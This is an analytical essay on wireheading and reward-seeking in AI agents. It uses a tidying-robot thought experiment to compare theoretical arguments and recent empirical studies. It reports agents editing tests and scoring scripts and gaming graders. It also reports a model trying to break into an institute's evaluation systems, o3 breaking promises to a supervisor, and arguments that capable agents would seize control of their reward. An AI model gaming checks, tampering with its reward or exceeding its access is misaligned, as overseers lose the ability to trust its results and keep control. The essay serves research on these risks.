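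Similar behaviour appears when the hidden objective concerns safety. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses small grid puzzles from 2017 in which the agent sees one reward and a separate, hidden score measures what the designers want. Without any training on the puzzles, leading language models earned high visible rewards but did worse on the hidden objective. Training them on the visible reward raised it further, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell.

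User reports suggest that gaming is more common than tampering, though the evidence is weak. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automatic classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. The complaints are unverified, one complaint can carry several labels, and users are more likely to notice some kinds of misbehaviour than others.

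Almost none of this is wireheading in the strict sense. The models in the benchmarks have frozen weights and learn nothing from their scores, so they have no reward signal to tamper with. An agent that edits a scoring script during a test gets no reward for it, but the edit is relevant evidence that the agent is able and willing to interfere with a grader.

### Different remedies

Designers can deal with the socks under the bed by improving the rule, for example by having the person look under the bed before pressing the button or visit at random times. These changes don't affect a robot that has shorted the wire, because the register reads 1 whatever the rule is. Armouring the wire does nothing about the socks, so Africa and Ting prescribe a different remedy for each problem.

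Benchmarks contain examples of both wireheading and gaming a specified objective. Gabor and colleagues check programs against tests the agent has never seen, which exposes hard-coded answers, and separately detect edits to the test files. They found that a language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases, and that the unseen tests added little. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searches the records of its agent tests for two kinds of cheating, solution contamination and grader gaming. Judging by their names, the first could be addressed by keeping the answers out of the agent's reach and the second by fixing the scoring.

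Spelling out the rule more fully helps only partly. When Phan and colleagues added to their prompts either "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to submit one's own work, cheating often fell substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with the reminder. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that explicit prohibitions, or permission to give up on a task, lowered the rate without bringing it to zero.

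Preventing some kinds of gaming also requires a protected channel. An agent that reads the answer key leaves the scoring intact, but the obvious remedy is to restrict access to the key. The UK institute learned this from a test it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt caused no harm, but the institute acknowledges that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

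Fixing one problem can also make the other harder to prevent. Suppose the designers keep finding socks under the bed, so they replace the person with cameras in every corner and a program that counts stray objects. The rule is now much harder to game, but the robot's reward depends on a dozen cameras and their cables, all within its reach, instead of one button and one wire.

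## The argument that a reward maximiser will take over its reward

A robot that can reach its own cameras, button and wiring has the means to wirehead. The classical argument holds that a capable enough robot also has a reason to. Applied to the tidying robot, the argument has four premises:

1. The robot chooses whichever plan it predicts will bring the most reward over time.
2. It can learn what produces its reward, including the button, the wire and the register.
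3. It can interfere with this equipment, and people probably won't stop it.
4. Interfering brings more reward than tidying over the period the robot plans for.

It follows that the robot will interfere.

The argument is valid, so nearly all the disagreement is about its premises. Some premises will become easier to accept as robots improve, since a robot that understands electricity and can use a screwdriver is more likely to know about the wire and to reach it. But greater ability does not by itself show that a robot chooses its plans by predicted reward.

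Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, build that premise into their definition of a reinforcement learning agent. Their agent takes the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r

where the sum runs over every state s and reward r. B(s | a) is the agent's probability that the action leads to state s, and B(r | s) is its probability of receiving reward r there. Suppose the robot is sure it can tidy the room, but expects the person to notice and press the button only 60% of the time. Tidying is then worth 0.6. If the robot is sure that a battery on the wire would set the register to 1, connecting one is worth 1. The state of the room matters only through the reward the robot expects to receive in it. Everitt and Hutter's own example is a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent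 one tries to win, and a sufficiently intelligent one alters its sensors so that they always report the maximum.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies the problem using a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program for the box. The box runs the program on the observation the world returns and gives the agent the result. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged.

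They modelled their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful for asking what an ideal reward maximiser would do. According to the reference article *Delusion Box*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

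Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It does not know at first that it has a box. Let P be the probability it gives to having one, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has a box but does not use it. Programming the box to write a constant reward of 1 is worth at least P. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, because in a world without a box the agent could at best earn 1. The agent will therefore use the box no later than when

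P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.6 honestly will use the box by the time it is 71% sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 will do so by the time it is 91% sure. It may well switch sooner, since the formula errs in favour of honest work. But Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P to rise as high as necessary, and a robot that never looks behind the wall may never become 71% sure. Their assumption is another form of the classical argument's second premise.

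Agents with objectives other than reward also use the delusion box, which lets them alter their own observations. An agent with a goal defined by its observations uses it to produce the observations that count as success. An agent that aims to predict its next observation uses it to make that observation predictable. Ring and Orseau found one exception, an agent that seeks knowledge. It doesn't use the box constantly because it can't learn anything about the world that way.

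The reinforcement learning agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, so it still sees the world clearly. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour with human drug use, but note that the agent keeps its ability to reason. They also consider a simple case in which the world can replace the agent's code with a program that never gets any reward. The reinforcement learning agent then has the same best policy as an agent designed only to preserve its own code, because its reward is fixed at 1 and only replacement could lower it. They present these results as "statements" with supporting "arguments", which are less rigorous than theorems and proofs.

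Hibbard compares the agent programming the box to Olds and Milner's rats pressing the lever. The comparison covers the act and its payoff, but the rats had already felt the current when they learned to press for it, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent predicts the payoff in advance. The rats are therefore good evidence that an animal will repeat wireheading, but much weaker evidence that an agent would plan to wirehead in the first place.

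Aslanides's master's thesis, *AIXIJS* (2016), demonstrates an agent that plans to take over its own reward. The agent, a practical approximation of AIXI, explores a maze in search of a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile alters the agent's sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches for the dispenser until the sensor tile comes within those six steps, then heads straight for the sensor tile. Afterwards every action is equally rewarding, so the agent has no incentive to do anything useful.

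The agent set off for the tile before it had ever stepped on it, so its world model must already have included the tile's effect. Aslanides built the demonstration to illustrate wireheading, which he calls almost by definition the rational choice for an agent whose goal is to maximise reward. The program confirms that the conclusion follows when a programmer supplies the premises, but it does not test whether an agent would discover such a tile unaided or whether training would produce such a planner.

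### Scoring the world instead of the observations

A capable planner can also refuse the delusion box, depending on what it evaluates. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes an agent that infers a model of the world from its observations and actions, then calculates utility (its measure of how good things are) from that model. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs, which he cannot see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be well, so he would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they really were.

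His first toy world has three on-off variables that follow a fixed rule, except that one of them breaks the rule at random 1% of the time. The agent sees two of the variables and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third, which it has to infer. It can also switch on a delusion box and choose what it sees. With no information about the hidden variable, its expected score is 0.5 whatever it does. Watching the other two variables improves its guesses. The agent leaves the box off because using it would cut off this information, and the random changes would then make its estimate steadily worse.

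Hibbard proves this for the example and acknowledges that he has no proof for a broad class of agents. The reasoning also depends on the world being partly unpredictable. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model has no further need to look, so it would lose nothing by using the box. Someone also has to describe the target in terms that will match something in a model the agent has not yet learned. Everitt and Hutter point out that this may be very hard for a vague aim such as making people happy, or when the model is a neural network that its designers cannot interpret.

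They compare the two designs with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user perfect delusions but makes them useless to the real world. The reward maximiser would enter it and Hibbard's agent would not, so intelligence alone does not make an agent choose the box. The design of observation-utility agents, which judge predicted futures by their present standards, relies on the same point.

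### What reward stands for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent which learns its goal from reward can never determine from that reward what it is for, as a designer might hope it would. They illustrate this with a magic box that displays a number showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent can suppose that its goal is a high number on the box, or for the camera to see a high number. Both hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed, as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

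The tidying robot is in the same position. Every reward so far has followed both a tidy room and a pulse in the wire. Suppose it now briefly connects a battery to the wire in an untidy room. It should receive 0 if reward comes from tidiness and 1 if reward comes from the register. It receives 1. Cutting the wire in a tidy room would also favour the register, since the robot would then receive nothing. No test can favour tidiness, because any reward the robot learns from has to arrive through the register. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), an earlier paper by Cohen, describes the same ambiguity between the reward an operator gives and the reward a computer has stored. Both accounts can be accurate if nobody has tampered with the memory.

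Everitt and Hutter prove a related result about an agent that treats reward only as evidence of what its designers value. If the agent takes that evidence at face value, it ranks actions exactly as a plain reward maximiser does, so it has the same incentive to wirehead. They propose restricting the actions it may choose.

Cohen and colleagues rely on six assumptions, each of which Cohen defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Many of the exceptions below are Cohen's own.

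| Assumption | For the tidying robot | Grounds for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It considers that reward may come from the register | Turner denies that trained agents will mainly pursue reward |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | It sees that a test of the wire is worth making | Designs that keep an agent close to human behaviour may prevent this |
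| 3. It has no large built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended | It does not dismiss the register idea in advance | A program that has only ever seen chessboards probably would dismiss it |
| 4. Testing the two ideas costs little | A few steps with a battery are a small loss | The cost is large for an agent that plans only a short way ahead |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough options can probably manage it | It finds some way to reach the wire | Shutting the agent and its operator in a sealed room might rule it out |
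| 6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game it is possible to win | People who try to stop it fail | Cohen applies this only to agents far beyond human level |

The first four assumptions concern whether the agent would want to interfere, and the last two whether it would succeed. Cohen gives at most a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without regard to the argument would happen to violate at least one of the six assumptions. This is a personal judgement, and Cohen describes the figure as deliberately optimistic.

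Cohen later noticed that the argument also assumes the agent can run the test. An agent cannot find out which idea is right if it knows it will receive no more reward and maximises what it would have received. It should then pursue both, by putting a 1 in front of the camera and trying to raise the number on the box. Ending the reward removes the agent's reason to experiment, but it still has some reason to interfere with the camera.

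Turner makes a more basic objection in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and does not tell the agent what is good. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, the agent has to observe what brings reward, work out why, and act on the answer. Cohen says this amounts to deliberately optimising reward, and that an agent that finds it works should at least consider the same strategy elsewhere.

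The reply makes it hard to believe that a very capable agent would never work out where its reward comes from, but I don't think it shows that the agent would judge all its plans by reward. A person can quickly learn how a new game is scored and play hard to win without wanting to edit the score. The writer gwern has argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records this argument and asks for proofs or experiments that would show when it holds.

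### When interfering pays

Even a pure reward maximiser will leave the wire alone if interfering would earn it less reward overall. Suppose tidying earns the robot an average reward of 0.6 a step. Opening the wall and connecting a battery takes ten steps, during which the robot earns nothing, and afterwards it earns 1 a step. Over T steps, tidying earns 0.6T and interfering earns T − 10. These are equal at 25 steps, so interfering earns more only over longer horizons. Over 100 steps, for example, it earns 90 and tidying earns 60.

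The break-even horizon is the number of steps lost divided by the gain in reward per step. If tidying gave a reward of 0.9 a step, the robot would need to look 100 steps ahead for interfering to be worthwhile. In the AIXIjs maze, by contrast, the tile gives so much reward that any ordinary loss is negligible.

| What the robot expects | Total from tidying | Total from interfering |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 12 | 10 |
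| 25 steps | 15 | 15 |
| 100 steps | 60 | 90 |
| No end, discount rate γ = 0.9 | 6 | 3.5 |
| No end, discount rate γ = 0.99 | 60 | 90.4 |
| 100 steps, with a 40% chance that someone switches it off during the attempt | 60 | 54 |
| 100 steps, with a 1% chance of a switch-off between steps once the battery is connected | 60 | 59.5 |

Discounting has much the same effect as a short horizon. With no fixed end, tidying is worth 0.6 / (1 − γ) and interfering is worth γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ), because the first reward from the battery comes ten steps late. Interfering is worth more when γ¹⁰ > 0.6, which means γ is above about 0.95.

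The robot's best plan depends just as much on the chance of being stopped and on what happens next. Over 100 steps, tidying is the better plan if the risk that someone will catch the robot during the attempt and switch it off is more than one in three. If the person would only remove the battery and send the robot back to work, the risk would have to exceed 83% for tidying to be better, because the robot would lose only ten steps' reward.

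If the risk continues after the robot has interfered, a long horizon can favour tidying over interfering. With a 1% risk at each step, interfering yields slightly less reward than tidying over 100 steps, and over 1,000 steps it yields about 100, compared with 600 for tidying. A far-sighted robot would then tidy unless it could find a way to reduce the risk. Cohen's fifth and sixth assumptions are meant to show that a very advanced agent could probably find one.

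These sums compare amounts of predicted reward, so they matter only to an agent that chooses by predicted reward. Everitt and Hutter's reinforcement learning agent does so by definition, as does Ring and Orseau's, and Aslanides programmed the maze agent to do so. A trained robot chooses by a learned value function, which might score the battery plan at 1 a step, or might value button presses or clean floors and give the plan no value. Training with reward is compatible with either result, but the classical argument assumes that the robot will choose by predicted reward.

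## What a learning agent comes to want: the reward or what precedes it

A trained robot judges plans with its value function, so it wants whatever gained value while it was learning. Credit assignment determines what gains value, and it can easily assign value to the wrong features. In Byrnes's example, a person unexpectedly wins a prize, and their brain may credit either hard work or a pair of lucky underwear.

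In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a model-based agent as a planner with desires and a demon that edits them. The demon compares the reward signal with the planner's own estimate of how well things are going. If the planner values a result at 10 and gets a reward of −5 for it, the demon lowers the planner's desire for that result. The demon doesn't understand the world or know what the reward is for, so it follows rules of thumb, such as adjusting the value of whatever the planner is thinking about at that moment. Byrnes calls the planner and demon together a reward-maximising agent. But the planner, which decides whether to open the wall, may want something other than reward.

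The tidying robot can want the reward signal only if its world model contains a concept of the signal and credit assignment has given that concept value. Similarly, people can't plan to bring about something they have never conceived of, however much they would enjoy it. The robot's camera doesn't show the reward register, so the robot may tidy for months before it works out that the register exists, and by then it will have other desires.

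Credit assignment can also turn a means into an end. When Byrnes first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while he found himself reaching for it with no idea why. A robot could similarly come to value button presses for their own sake, although at first they mattered to it only because reward followed.

### Why the button gains value and the signal may not

Byrnes names three things that affect whether the signal itself gains value: timing, a "finders keepers" effect, and priors.

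If credit goes mainly to whatever came slightly before the error, the signal gets less of it, because the signal causes the error and so arrives at almost the same moment. When the first press produces an error, the most noticeable thing the robot has just seen is a finger on the button, so the press gains value.

The press keeps this advantage later on. Suppose the person looks in on a tidy room on only half the days. Without discounting, the tidy room is worth about 0.5 and the press is worth 1. Each time the robot sees the button go down, the error is 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. When the register then changes to 1, the error is 1 − 1 = 0.

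How far back a learner assigns credit for an outcome depends on how it is built. A person who feels sick turns against foods eaten a few hours earlier, not a few seconds earlier, apparently because the neurons that represent a taste stay marked for hours after they fire. If a robot's credit window also covered the moment after a reward arrived, the change in its reward register could receive some of the credit.

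"Finders keepers" means that the first concept to predict a reward well tends to keep the credit for it. Psychologists call this effect blocking. If a rat has already learned that a light predicts food, and a tone then accompanies the light, the rat learns little about the tone.

A simple model shows how this protects the robot from wanting the signal. Each feature of a situation has a weight, and the predicted reward is the sum of the weights of the features that are present. With two features, the press and the signal in the wire, the error is

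error = reward − (weight of press + weight of signal)

After each reward, the algorithm adds the prediction error, multiplied by a learning rate, to the weight of every feature that was present. Suppose the robot has seen hundreds of presses, so the press has a weight of 1. It then reads a wiring diagram and learns that a signal accompanies every press. The signal enters its world model with a weight of 0. At the next press, the robot predicts 1 + 0 = 1 and receives 1. The error is 0, so the signal's weight does not change. It will still be 0 after ten thousand more presses, so the robot will know about the signal without wanting it.

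Byrnes compares this to candy. Children learn early that eating candy brings reward. Some later learn that certain neural signals accompany the same reward, but that doesn't make them want the signals.

The same arithmetic shows how the protection can fail.

| When the robot learns about the signal | Final weight of the press | Final weight of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| After the press has reached a weight of 1 | 1 | 0 |
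| When the press has a weight of 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Before its first reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At any time, if one press in five fails to send a signal and the robot can see which | 0 | 1 |

In the middle two rows, the features split whatever error remains when the robot learns about the signal. In the last row, the wire is corroded, and a small lamp lights when a signal passes. Reward comes whenever the lamp lights and never when it stays dark, even if the person has pressed the button. Only weights of 0 for the press and 1 for the signal predict this correctly. Without the lamp, the robot could not tell which presses sent a signal, and the weight on the press would settle at about 0.8. Blocking therefore protects the robot only while the press predicts reward at least as well as the signal does.

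Real value functions are not simple sums. In a neural network, an update that raises the value of presses may also raise the value of related concepts, including the signal, so blocking would probably be weaker than in the table.

Priors are built-in biases about which concepts can receive credit. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before illness, but they do not easily learn to link sounds with illness or tastes with shocks. Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea may receive information about tastes but not about sounds. He also suspects a bias towards simple functions of sensory input, which would favour a visible, clicking button over an abstract idea like the contents of a register, though he says he is still confused about how this works. This bias need not carry over to machines.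 If a designer fed the register's contents to the value function as an ordinary input, they would be as simple and noticeable as the button.

None of these effects rules out a desire for the signal. Sometimes the agent will be thinking about the signal when an error arrives, and the signal will get some of the credit. But food, friendship and everything else the agent thinks about will get credit too, so Byrnes expects only a weak wireheading drive. In this essay he advises against controlling a robot with a remote-control reward button, but says only that the robot might or might not want to grab it. He is firmer about the red button, which he thinks the agent would probably seize.

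### Turner's thesis

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training with reward does not usually produce agents that mainly want reward. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient training. In this kind of training, a network produces actions directly, and the algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely. After each action, the algorithm changes the network's weights by

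α × G × (the direction that makes that action more likely)

where α is the learning rate and G is the discounted sum of the rewards that came after the action. Reward enters the formula only as a multiplier that sets the size of the change. The network doesn't have to receive G as an input or to predict it. Turner therefore suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which has no suggestion of pleasure.

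He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. For example, given the choice between eating a pizza for no reward and getting the reward without eating it, a reward optimiser takes the reward. Because the definition is about what the agent chooses, a reward optimiser doesn't need to represent reward explicitly.

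In Turner's example, a person presses a button that updates an AI's network whenever the AI puts trash in a can. The network is processing trash, cans and arm movements at the time, so the updates strengthen whatever recognises trash and picks it up. Once the AI learns what the button does, it could predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more in future. But its training has not strengthened any tendency to seek updates, so the prediction gives it no reason to press.

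The argument depends on what the agent was thinking when the reward came. Turner describes someone who eats pizza with friends while thinking about the friends, the shop and the slice. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought, and repetition could produce someone who cares about reward for its own sake. Turner asks why an agent early in training would think about reward more than about, say, the blue wall of the room where it puts away trash.

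A common objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the training environment, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly want other things.

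Some reinforcement learning algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, spreads the value of a large reward back to every situation from which the agent can reach it. Turner points out that if this applied to people, anyone who could travel to a supply of cocaine would end up doing so. The proofs assume very thorough exploration, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

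The robot might still hit the button by accident early in training, which would make it more likely to hit the button again. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do. A robot that wants a tidy room and understands the button would then avoid pressing it, because doing so would turn it into a robot that no longer tidies. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope adds that such a robot would probably still want control of the button to stop people from changing its values, so it would take the button even though it did not want any reward.

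People are the hardest case for Turner. He accepts that some people care strongly about something like reward and that many care about it weakly. He thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, which is close to the choice he uses to define a reward optimiser. But he says he does not know how pleasure relates to reward prediction errors in the brain, and he still expects reward to be a secondary motive in intelligent agents.

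### Would a smarter agent want reward?

Turner's thesis is restricted to model-free training, and it is weaker if such training can produce an agent that plans for reward. According to gwern it can, as in a game where the left lever pays 1 and the right lever pays 0. A simple network that takes no input learns to pull the left lever, and if someone then swaps the levers and stops the training, it keeps pulling the left one forever. The same algorithm can also train a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. After a swap, that network might pull the wrong lever five times, get nothing, and then change to the other without any change to its weights, because it has learned a method for finding reward.

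This shows that a model-free algorithm can produce an agent that tracks reward, so knowing that an algorithm is model-free is little help in predicting whether its agent will do so. But in this game the task is to get the reward, so the network never has to choose between the two. The network also receives its rewards as input, unlike the tidying robot.

In the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Seth Herd, who has researched dopamine and human decision-making, argues that smart agents will optimise for reward. He points out that people use world models for their important decisions, so Turner's restricted thesis does not cover them. Yet people do not seem to pursue reward very consistently. They sacrifice their lives for others, and most say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. Herd thinks this is because people optimise for reward badly. They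 imagine a few striking results and roughly average how rewarding each would be. The pain of abandoning their family is so vivid that it outweighs the machine's pleasures. A more capable agent would make better estimates, so Herd expects it to pursue reward more strictly than people do, unless its designers took great care to prevent this.

Herd's argument is theoretical, not an experimental result. It is persuasive for an agent that scores plans by its best prediction of future reward, because better predictions would bring it closer to the classical reward maximiser. In Byrnes's agent, the world model could correctly predict that a battery would hold the register at 1 while the value function gave the plan no value, and more intelligence would not by itself remove this mismatch. The two views therefore differ mainly over whether becoming smarter changes how an agent scores its plans or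 only what it knows about them.

### Models that have already read about reward

Unlike the robot, language models know about reward before they receive any, because their pretraining text includes textbooks on reinforcement learning and stories about AIs that crave reward.

In 2022 Turner noted that he had not analysed agents that already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and in a later essay he withdrew one of his arguments because of this case. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to start early in reinforcement learning to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent would not yet know about reward at that stage. This describes people well enough, since they come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But a language model may already be thinking about reward when it first receives one, and training could strengthen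 those thoughts.

The number of tasks matters too. In the blocking model, suppose that a model trains on K kinds of task. Each kind has its own sign of success, such as a working program or a solved equation, and one feature, "the grader approves", accompanies success in all of them. If the model has this concept from the start, every success raises the weight of the grader's approval and the weight of that task's own sign by the same amount. The shared weight therefore equals the sum of all the separate ones, and in each task the two must add up to 1. This gives:

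weight of the grader's approval = K / (K + 1)

With one task, approval and the task's own sign each get half the credit. With nine tasks, approval gets 0.9 and each task's own sign gets 0.1. If the model learned about graders only after mastering every task, approval would get nothing. Policy-gradient training doesn't assign weights to concepts this directly, so the calculation illustrates the pressure toward approval but doesn't predict its size. Turner similarly wrote in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward from many directions at once. He added that the same training selects just as strongly for doing the tasks.

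Turner gives two other reasons for now considering reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Models may learn from their training text that smart AIs always chase reward, and then act out that stereotype. Developers have also found it easier than he expected to give models particular priorities, so they could probably deliberately make a model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

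He still holds that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, and that realistic reward functions do not represent goals. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a system that mainly optimises its reward signal. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Turner also warns against reading too much into models that write about reward in their reasoning. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way people write about AIs.

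### Testing whether models follow the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests for reward-seeking without relying on what models say. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers changed those beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred the opposite. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If the first copy uses the style its grader prefers much more often than the second copy uses that same style, the model is following the grader.

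They set the grader against a rival because their early experiments without one failed. Models inferred that if the grader liked a style, users or the company probably liked it too, so following the grader and trying to please users looked the same. They also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party. It mostly identified the right party, but models trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

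They then examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models' preference for the grader over each rival rose as training went on, while their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short programming tasks, but results on some others were mixed.

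The differences were larger in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when told that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when told the reverse. An early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time, so its honesty depended far less on what it was told about the grader.

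Training models to cheat strengthened the tendency. On one question of coding style, the openly available model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care about its grader's judgement, as one would expect from the case for reward-seeking in pretrained models. Højmark and colleagues do not show that the models want approval for its own sake, since a model that sought approval to protect some other goal would behave the same way. They also do not measure any attempt to interfere with the reward signal. They found the tendency mainly in coding, where developers apply a lot of reinforcement learning, and it may not extend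 to ordinary conversation.

Turner's later essay sets out conditions that would prove him wrong. His first prediction fails if a published result shows a system, trained by reinforcement learning, that meets all of these:

- Given a clear choice, it takes a higher reward signal without completing the task over completing the task without a higher signal, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
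- It learned this from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward, instead of merely finding an unintended way to complete the task.

His second prediction fails only if the first fails and the behaviour does not come from text about AI. Researchers could rule out that source by reproducing the behaviour in a model that had never read such text, by removing the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AIs and finding that the behaviour remained, or by tracing it to the reinforcement learning alone.

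Neither prediction appears to have failed by December 2026. The o3 result comes close to the first condition but does not meet it, because the model broke the promise as a way of completing the task and never gave up the task to get reward. The result does not meet the third condition either, because the model followed what it took to be the grader's wishes without tampering with the grader.

### Reward-seeking as one kind of fitness-seeking

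The o3 snapshots may have been pursuing something close to reward without pursuing the reward signal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls models with this wider family of motives fitness-seekers. In training and selection, the model acts, a grader scores the result, the score becomes reward, the reward changes the model's weights, and the developers decide whether to deploy the model. A fitness-seeker wants something near the end of this chain of events. It might want a high reward on the current task, a high discounted sum of rewards after its current action, or to be the model that the developers deploy.

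Redwood takes these motives seriously because each is a single goal that works in every training task, so training strengthens it in more situations than a narrow goal. A schemer, which plays along with training to serve some long-term aim of its own, also has one goal for all situations, but it has to keep reasoning about why playing along serves that aim. Doing well in training doesn't require this extra reasoning, so it might fade and leave only the habit of seeking fitness. Redwood is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all. Training could also produce a patchwork of narrower motives that together score well, which is much closer to what Byrnes and Turner describe.

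Whether an agent wireheads depends a lot on whether it wants the reward itself or one of the events that lead to it. Suppose an AI finds a bug that would let it overwrite the number its learning algorithm uses as reward, while its tests still fail and its recorded score stays low. The AI would use the bug if it wanted that number, but would ignore it if it wanted a high score from the grader. Similarly, a robot that valued presses of its reward button would ignore the wire that carries the signal.

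Redwood proposes an "honest test" that could distinguish some of these motives. Developers would truthfully offer an AI full control of its own training process inside an isolated system, then see whether it set its reward to the maximum. The table shows what an idealised agent of each kind would probably choose if it believed the offer.

| What the agent wants | What it does with the offer | Why |
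|---|---|---|
| High reward on the current task | Sets its reward to the maximum | Nothing after this task matters to it |
| High reward following its current action | Sets its reward to the maximum, if its present action can do so | It cares only about the reward that follows this action |
| To be the deployed model | Declines | The developers would see what it did and replace it |
| A long-term aim of its own | Declines | Being caught would spoil its plans |
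| Button presses | Ignores the offer, unless control of its training would bring more presses | The reward number has no value to it |

A refusal is therefore weak evidence of an agent's motives, and even an agent that wants reward might refuse an offer it does not trust. Training a model until it passes such tests may teach it to distrust the offers, or may favour models that want to be deployed over models that want reward.

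A follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes current models as a partial fit for this family. They hard-code answers to tests, train on test data and play down problems in their work, but their motives still look somewhat incoherent. One reader of Turner's later essay describes o3 similarly, as wanting to solve the task in a sense that sometimes includes tampering with the tests. The reader thinks o3 would probably not short-circuit its own reward if it could, and that its drive to succeed at any cost may not extend beyond certain kinds of coding work.

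## Why a video of the button does not satisfy the agent

A robot that values presses of its reward button recognises them by sight. A recording of a hand pressing the button looks much the same, and playing it takes less effort than tidying a room. A commenter on *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes's 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, thought that a really dumb agent would enjoy such videos because they give it the same sensory experiences as a real press. A smarter agent would care about the actual button, and a slightly smarter one would start to notice the wire behind it. If so, engineers would have to keep the agent's intelligence at just the right level.

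Byrnes replied that he was assuming continuous online learning. An agent that plays the video gets no reward afterwards, so it learns that the video is "not the real thing". He compared the agent to a woman who has always liked jazz but is now clinically depressed. She puts some on, finds that it isn't rewarding, turns it off and probably won't try again.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If an agent leaves the video for the button because it is intelligent, a dim robot should keep watching forever. If it leaves because the video gives no reward, a dim robot will stop watching after some attempts, while a brilliant robot that has stopped learning might keep watching.

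In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers controlling an AI by promising to press its reward button, and applies the same reasoning to other imitations. An AI that wants its red button pressed might also want other red buttons pressed. Those would bring no reward, and Byrnes expects the AI to learn quickly that only one button matters. A critic had doubted that the AI would end up wanting the button, since drug addicts develop odd wishes, such as finding an even better drug. Byrnes answered that the critic was picturing an AI that developers train and then deploy, whereas an AI that keeps learning tests each odd idea of what is good as soon as it acts on it.

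### One disappointing video

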